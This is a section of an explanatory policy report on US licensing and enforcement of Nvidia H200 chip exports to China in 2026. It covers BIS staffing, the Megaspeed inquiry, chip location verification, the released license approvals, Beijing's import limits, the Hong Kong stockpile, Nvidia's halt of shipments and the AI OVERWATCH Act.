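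In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that he wanted to increase the number of officers abroad from 12 to 30 (Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request*, 2025). His request for fiscal year 2027 would raise the bureau's budget from $235 million to $450 million and includes 40 officers abroad and 290 additional enforcement agents (Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*). At the July 2026 hearing on that request, Kessler called his enforcement unit "overburdened".

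For the H200, the shortage of inspectors is probably a smaller problem than limited access to the buyers' sites. BIS had approved only about two dozen companies, so even 11 officers could visit each one several times a year if Beijing allowed it. More staff would help most before approval, when someone has to search ownership records and check addresses, but would also matter if BIS licensed many more buyers.

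BIS responds to doubts about its enforcement by citing figures such as its $324 million in penalties for 2025 and the more than 90 officers it hired in 2026. The penalties were up from $16 million in 2024, according to Kessler's testimony, which the lawyer Olga Torres summarizes in *Export Controls Are Entering a New Era* (2026). Kessler said that by July 2026, administrative penalties were already double those of the year before.

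Peters gave a different total for fiscal year 2025, counting $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties, $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution. He compared this with enforcement funding of $87 million. The government's fiscal year ends in September, which may explain part of the difference between the totals. On either count, BIS was collecting much more than before.

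A few large cases account for much of the increase. Cadence Design Systems paid $95 million for exporting chip design technology to companies on the Entity List, and in February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million, the legal maximum, for exporting chipmaking equipment to another listed company. These cases show that BIS will punish large American companies, but they involved sales to forbidden customers, which investigators can prove from the seller's records. BIS did not have to prove what a licensed Chinese buyer had done with its computers.

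By November 2026, prosecutors in six investigations had charged 17 people with smuggling chips. Smugglers avoid the licensing system altogether, so these cases do not test whether BIS can police the customers it has approved.

### The Megaspeed inquiry

Enforcement also depends on whether investigators can pursue a case that is awkward for their superiors. The best-documented recent example is the inquiry into Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. That inquiry did not involve H200 licenses, but the same bureau would investigate a breach of their conditions.

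The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave their account of the investigation in a joint statement on November 16, 2026. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

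A week earlier, *The New York Times* had reported that the Commerce investigation suddenly stopped in late 2025 after months of work. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes the article. Citing unnamed officials, the newspaper wrote that Nvidia's general counsel had contacted the investigators in August 2025 and said he had Kessler's permission. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), which collects press reports on the case, adds that the investigators declined to meet him. Hours after they forwarded his emails, Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Commerce later paused its work at the Justice Department's request.

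A report carried by Yahoo Finance said investigators had to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler, a political appointee, according to YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026). The department has not said who gave that instruction. Nvidia said its lawyer contacted the department to provide information and help stop illegal shipments. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged it.

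*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the halt followed the lawyer's contact, but this does not prove that the contact caused the halt. Prosecutors often ask other agencies to pause while they build a criminal case. The reports do suggest that a company whose sales were under examination could reach the head of the bureau, and that he became involved in how his agents dealt with the company.

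Evidence of political influence is stronger for the decision on whether to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Bessent said publicly that Commerce had been slow to do so, and President Trump said of Commerce Secretary Lutnick, "He might have delayed it," but neither man explained why.

An H200 case would put BIS in a harder position. Kessler oversees both the officials who grant licenses and the agents who investigate breaches. If the agents found that a buyer was a front company, they would also be showing that their own bureau had approved it, in a program the president had announced.

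### Whether anyone can enforce the conditions

Critics such as Matt Pottinger doubted that anyone could enforce the ban on military use, and the Institute for Security and Technology expected the conditions to be hard to audit in China. In November, a BIS spokesperson defended the policy by saying that the January rule imposes "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants, Broadband Breakfast reported. The rule does impose these requirements, and the critics mostly accept that, but the statement doesn't address their doubt that BIS can find out whether buyers comply.

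The critics are right about the conditions on how the chips are used. Without logs it can trust, BIS would have to depend on informants, intercepted messages or a careless public tender. The criticism is weaker for the conditions that BIS can check in the United States. It is also weaker for the identity of the buyers, since reporters were able to find the empty offices.

Imperfect enforcement can still discourage large buyers such as Tencent and Alibaba from breaking the conditions, because they could lose their American supplies. A new company with no other business does not have that reason to be cautious, so the choice of buyers probably matters more than inspections after the sale.

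### Chips that report their location

Many members of Congress want to automate some of the inspectors' work. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on exported advanced AI chips, so that officials could tell if someone had diverted them.

The best-known mechanism works by timing a signal. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip answers with a secret key that no other device has. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so:

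maximum distance in kilometers = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If the chip's answer takes 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 kilometers of the server. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem closer, because the answer cannot arrive any sooner. A smuggler therefore cannot make a chip in Shanghai appear to be in Kuala Lumpur if the server is in Malaysia.

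Indirect cable routes and slow equipment make the location estimate less accurate. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, says the estimate is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country.

Location checks are much less useful for enforcing the January rule's conditions on H200s that are in China legally than for detecting smuggling in Southeast Asia. A check could reveal that chips licensed for Shenzhen had moved to Xi'an, but not that other chips had moved from a startup to a military institute across Beijing. It would also miss a barred user logging in remotely, because the chip doesn't move.

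The version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would let Commerce choose between this technology and other mechanisms, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories". The blogger Laiba Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that periodic visits need not be surprise visits, so a buyer could move chips back before the inspectors arrived. Commerce would have up to a year to impose the requirement, and would have to do so only "to the maximum extent practicable".

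In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relates the account from MIT Technology Review, the representatives never put this in writing and Nvidia did not comment.

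Nvidia publicly objected mainly to remote control of its chips. In August 2025, after Chinese authorities had questioned it about the H20, the company wrote that its chips had no "kill switches" or back doors and should not have any. A location check requires neither, but a chip that sends data to an American company could add to Chinese suspicions.

By late November 2026, Nvidia had announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the location and identity of Nvidia products. The software already monitored more than 100,000 GPUs, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia also said it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. It gave no start date for the software requirement, and a customer that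 meant to divert chips could stop running the program. The loss of signal would be a warning, but someone would still have to inspect the site to find out what had happened.

The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law in early December. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill along with two other measures, including the AI OVERWATCH Act. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support on December 3, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval the sponsors needed, but leaders had not yet released the final text. The same day, Jensen Huang acknowledged to senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

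## Licenses, shipments and the halt in 2026

By May 11, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved exports of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, but none had shipped. Six months later, several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, another 600,000 were reportedly in Hong Kong, and Nvidia had stopped shipping the chip. The US conditions delayed and reduced the sales, but after May Beijing was the main obstacle.

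### The licensing records

BIS normally keeps license applications confidential, but the Export Control Reform Act makes an exception if withholding the information would harm the national interest. Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used this exception on November 19, 2026, to release documents that include a BIS summary dated May 11 and details of individual applications.

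Companies had asked to export 3,444,160 chips, J News Network reported, and BIS had approved about a quarter of that number in 21 applications. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) gives these figures for individual buyers:

| Buyer | Main business | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Social media | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
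| Tencent | Messaging, games and cloud computing | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | Online retail and cloud computing | 75,000 | – | 75,000 |
| DiDi | Ride-hailing | – | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | Short videos | – | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | Internet search | 43,000 | – | 43,000 |
| BYD | Cars | 4,000 | – | 4,000 |

These approvals add up to 572,000 chips. Other buyers presumably account for the remaining 307,868.

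The figure for BYD conflicts with an earlier report. *The New York Times* reported that BIS had approved Baidu, BYD and Tesla's Shanghai operation for tens of thousands of chips each, according to Times of AI. Either BIS approved more chips for BYD after May, or one of the two figures is wrong.

The records cover December 2025 to May 2026. On December 19, Nvidia applied to export 445,000 H200s to Tencent, eleven days after President Trump announced the sales and almost four weeks before BIS published its conditions in the January rule. The government was still negotiating license terms with Nvidia in February, so the December date probably marks the first applications rather than the first licenses.

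### How BIS reduced the quantities

The gap of about 2.6 million chips between requests and approvals overstates outright refusals, because it includes buyers that BIS approved for fewer chips than they wanted. For example, Nvidia asked to send Tencent 445,000 chips and BIS allowed 75,000. The gap probably also includes applications that were still pending. BIS has said that it gave Congress information on denials too, which implies that it refused some applications entirely.

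Seven of the nine approvals in the table are for exactly 75,000 chips, the limit per customer that officials were discussing in March. That limit was supposed to cover H200s and MI325Xs together, but ByteDance and Tencent each received approval for 75,000 chips from Nvidia and another 75,000 from AMD. The AMD approvals name subsidiaries as the buyers, so BIS may have treated the subsidiaries as separate customers, or it may have applied the limit to each supplier. An unpublished license term could also limit each company group to 75,000 chips in total, in which case the headline figure of 879,868 would count part of the allowance twice.

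AMD's approvals are hard to reconcile with the volume cap. IFP estimated that the cap would allow exports of about 29,600 MI325X chips, but BIS approved exports of at least 300,000 AMD chips. To export that many under the cap, AMD would have to have shipped 600,000 to US customers, more than seven times IFP's estimate of AMD's worldwide sales.

An error in the estimate is unlikely to explain a gap this large. BIS may have applied the cap to shipments rather than licenses, which would leave AMD licensed to export chips that it could never truthfully certify. BIS could also have approved the applications as exceptions to the cap. Or some of the chips may have been weaker AMD models with caps of their own, though J News Network's account of the documents mentions only the MI325X.

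Subtracting AMD's 300,000 chips from BIS's total leaves at most 579,868 approved for Nvidia, which is below every published estimate of the H200 cap. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s available in January, so it could have filled these licenses without new production. The limit per customer therefore seems to have restricted Nvidia more than the cap did. The close match between BIS's total and CNAS's estimate of the two caps combined now looks like a coincidence.

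### How closely BIS examined the buyers

Every application from Nvidia and AMD listed the risk of diversion as "low", according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Because the rating was the same in every application, it could not help officials tell risky buyers from safe ones.

Nvidia's applications named Maginfra and New Matrix, the two companies that *The New York Times* had traced to empty offices. Several also named Inspur's subsidiary Aivres. Mast called Maginfra and New Matrix "fake companies" and said it would be of "tremendous concern" if BIS had approved sales to them. The *Times* had already reported that BIS had cleared both to buy or handle H200s. Neither company responded to CNBC's questions.

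Chris McGuire, a former US official, found it "astonishing" that companies the Defense Department had designated as Chinese military companies received more than 30 percent of the chips. That percentage is correct for approvals: Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD account for 272,000 of the 879,868 approved chips, or 31 percent. But the department added some approved buyers to its list only after BIS had cleared them, Bloomberg Law reported. Tencent had been on the list since January 2025, so at least 17 percent of the approved chips were for a company already on it.

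Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, saw the same records as evidence of restraint. He pointed out that BIS had approved only about one in four and did not seem to be approving everything "willy nilly". This shows that BIS limited the number of chips, but not that it vetted the buyers carefully. It could have cut every request to 75,000 chips without checking any of the companies. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, concluded that BIS seemed to have approved the licenses "with little scrutiny".

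### The reported pressure on reviewers

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 exports faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, which relied on three people with knowledge of the matter. Two of them said Kessler had in some cases told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*).

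Commenting on the released records, a BIS spokesperson told CNBC that licensing decisions involve "consultation among multiple U.S. Government agencies". That is consistent with the claim about Kessler, because BIS can consult the State Department and then approve a license that the department opposes.

Doing so would not necessarily break any rule, since Commerce can decide against the other departments unless one of them appeals. It matters more whether they appealed and lost, or did not appeal because they knew what the president wanted, but outsiders can't find out because licensing is confidential.

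The Information reported that the pressure came "in recent months", so it may mostly concern licenses that BIS granted after May 11. If so, the released records would not show those licenses.

Another report describes Kessler as unusually involved in individual cases. More than 20 people told Bloomberg about problems at BIS, according to Tom's Hardware. Kessler reportedly insisted on examining nearly every application himself and told companies to "simply call him" for an approval. BIS had lost 101 employees, or 19 percent of its staff, and companies waited months for decisions. The two accounts are compatible, because an official who reads every file can hold up most applications while speeding up a few. Both rely on unnamed sources, but many sources describe the same habit of deciding cases personally.

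### The first shipments

The released tables mark the approved applications as "Approved, not shipped". EconoTimes interprets this as a licensing status that does not show what happened to the chips after May 11. The label is consistent with what Reuters found at the time. Shepardson and Freifeld recalled in July that, in May, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s but no deliveries had taken place.

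On July 14, Kessler told Congress that shipments had begun but that there had been "very few". Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that his statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland. The same day, Reuters reported that a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and two other Chinese companies were among the latest to receive US approval. The total for the year is therefore probably higher than 879,868.

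James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that in August ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries under Chinese import licenses. This does not conflict with Kessler's testimony, because the chips he mentioned in July may have gone only as far as Hong Kong, or to other buyers.

By early November, several major Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, a source told Reuters, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Small quantities had also arrived through intermediaries and indirect routes.

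Nvidia's accounts provide a rough check on these reports. The numbers of chips below assume the reported price of $27,000 each:

| Nvidia's quarter | Revenue from H200 sales to China | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ended July 26 | Less than $890 million | Fewer than 33,000 |
| Reported on November 17 | $2.4 billion | 89,000 |

Nvidia may have sold up to about 122,000 chips in the two quarters combined. The number of H200s could be lower, because the November figure includes related chips, or higher, if the price per chip was lower than assumed. Either way, Nvidia sold far fewer H200s than BIS had approved.

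### Beijing's import limits

Outsiders know about Beijing's limits mainly from press reports. China's industry ministry and its main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, did not respond when Reuters asked about the limits.

China eased its limits on imports somewhat during the year. In January, Chinese customs officials told their agents not to let H200s in. In July, officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited quantities for training AI models, according to a report in The Information that Reuters cited. The same report put the possible total at fewer than 200,000 chips. By August, the Chinese government was granting import licenses case by case, but James reported that most of the chips each company could buy under its US license had to stay outside the mainland. In November, Beijing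 still had not approved large-scale imports.

Officials also wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference, or running finished models. The H200 is useful for training, especially with Nvidia's software, because Chinese alternatives have yet to match some of its capabilities. Inference is easier to move to domestic chips, and demand for it grows as more people use AI. Beijing's policy therefore gives Chinese developers some American chips where they help most, while keeping a large market for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers.

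The policy also works against one of Washington's main reasons for allowing the sales, which was to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. A company that trains its models on Nvidia chips but has to run them on Chinese ones must make its software work on both.

Chinese companies would have bought more H200s if they could. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $850,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. At $27,000 each, the eight chips would cost $216,000. The price probably tripled because buyers were competing for the few chips that got in. The server's other parts are also expensive, but they cannot explain the increase.

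### The stockpile in Hong Kong

About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November, awaiting shipment to the mainland, two people told Reuters. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China, but Chinese customs treats it as a separate territory, and a chip becomes an import only when it crosses to the mainland. A chip in Hong Kong can therefore have met every American condition and still lack Beijing's permission.

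Beijing's demand that companies keep most of their chips outside the mainland may explain why so many ended up there. A Chinese company that wanted to put them in Malaysia instead would have faced a presumption of denial from BIS.

The stockpile is difficult to reconcile with other counts:

- **Kessler's testimony.** If very few H200s had reached Hong Kong or the mainland by July 14, nearly all of the 600,000 must have arrived in the following 16 weeks.
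- **Nvidia's revenue.** At $27,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $16.2 billion, about five times what Nvidia reported from H200 sales to China over two quarters.
- **BIS's approvals.** The May records allow for at most 579,868 Nvidia chips, so a legal stockpile of 600,000, plus the chips that reached the mainland, would require later approvals. BIS did approve more buyers after May, but the quantities are not public.
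- **Nvidia's own description.** The company told the Washington Examiner that it had made "limited shipments" under the H200 program. That would be an odd way to describe 600,000 chips.

Nvidia may still own most of the chips. A company normally records a sale when the customer takes control of the goods, so Nvidia could move chips to a warehouse in Hong Kong without reporting any revenue. The stockpile could also include chips that arrived outside the licensing system, or the two sources may have overstated its size. Nvidia did not respond to Reuters' questions about the stockpile. The revenue figures are firmer evidence of how many chips Chinese customers had bought, but they don't rule out a large unsold stock.

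If the chips were licensed, the importer also owed the 25 percent tariff on them. At an import value of $12,000 per chip, the tariff would total $1.8 billion.

The reports also differ on how many chips each company could buy. James put the US allowance at up to 100,000 per company, while the May records show 75,000 from each supplier. BIS may have raised the quantity during the summer, or James's figure may have been approximate.

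### Which government held the chips back

Early in 2026, Washington had not settled its license terms, and Chinese customs was turning H200s away. Either obstacle alone would have stopped the chips.

By May, BIS had granted licenses, and Beijing's limits had become tighter than the US ones. BIS had approved more than four times the 200,000 chips that Beijing was reportedly willing to admit. Chinese companies would probably have received no more chips if BIS had dropped its cap and every other condition that summer, but they could have received several hundred thousand more if Beijing had allowed the imports. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, also told CNBC that sales were small because Beijing had not authorized imports.

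The US demand for a list of remote users may have made Beijing more reluctant to allow the chips in, but this was probably a secondary reason. Reports of the customs ban appeared on January 14, the day after BIS announced its conditions and before any Chinese company had to supply such a list under the new rule. Reuters attributed the restrictions to a general reluctance to rely on American technology, which would also apply to an H200 sold without conditions.

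The American conditions would have mattered much more if Beijing had welcomed the chips. Companies had applied for 3.4 million, of which BIS had approved about 880,000 by May. Even if BIS later approved more, the limit per customer would have kept Tencent, for example, far below the quantity it wanted.

### Nvidia stops shipping

Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced on a November 17 earnings call that the company had stopped selling licensed Hopper chips, including the H200, to China. Nvidia later confirmed that it had stopped "despite receiving some licenses".

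Stopping the sales cost Nvidia little, because the $2.4 billion it had just reported from them was less than 3 percent of its data center revenue in the previous quarter alone, and the tariff made the chips less profitable than its other products. Rasgon called H200 shipments to China "a rounding error". Continuing them had also become awkward. *The New York Times* had published its report on New Matrix ten days earlier, the government had recently restricted remote access, and Congress was preparing to question Huang and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Nvidia's board had also set up a national security committee. Within days, California's attorney general subpoenaed the company over whether its chips had reached China and whether it had misled investors, according to EconoTimes.

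The halt is Nvidia's decision and does not cancel the licenses. BIS normally grants licenses for four years, so Nvidia could resume shipments if Beijing changed its policy and BIS did not revoke the licenses. The chips already in Hong Kong could still go to the buyers named in their licenses if Beijing let the chips in.

Nvidia also continues to sell products other than the H200 in China. Customers in China and Hong Kong accounted for about 9.5 percent of its total revenue in the quarter, several times the H200's share. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with US export rules. The cards' combined list price was more than $35 billion, over ten times the H200 revenue Nvidia had reported for the two quarters.

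AMD had approvals for at least 300,000 chips, but the released records show no shipments by May. When the records came out, AMD told The Hill that it "complies with applicable U.S. export control laws and regulations", which does not indicate how many chips it had sent.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act and the December hearings

Mast had been trying to give Congress a say over these licenses since December 2025, when he introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in response to Trump's announcement. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 on January 21, according to *The H200 Paradox* (Crosley, 2026). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was among the bill's opponents.

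The version of the bill before the committee would give the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees 30 days to review and possibly block a license, according to Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026). The bill would also temporarily ban Blackwell sales, turning the administration's current policy into law.

The AI OVERWATCH Act advanced as part of the annual defense bill. Senator Jim Banks secured its inclusion in the Senate version in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its defense bill, while the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's. The GAIN AI Act had failed at the next stage a year earlier, but by early December congressional leaders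 had agreed to include the AI OVERWATCH Act.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw no need for further restrictions on Nvidia's exports after the November rule on remote access. That rule mainly covers chips in other countries, so it does not address the committee's complaint about how BIS chose H200 buyers in China.

Huang was due to testify before three House committees on December 1. Two days later, he acknowledged to senators that smuggling had occurred. This supports the case for better enforcement, but it is not evidence that licensed buyers had diverted H200s.

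The AI OVERWATCH Act might not let Congress stop many sales. Its supporters modeled it on the review of arms sales, in which Congress can block a sale only by passing a resolution that the president can veto. If the final text works the same way, opponents would need two-thirds of both chambers to block an H200 license that the president supported. The 30-day review could still matter, because Congress would see each license before it took effect. With such a review, members could have asked about New Matrix's empty office before BIS cleared the company, rather than learning about it from a newspaper months later.
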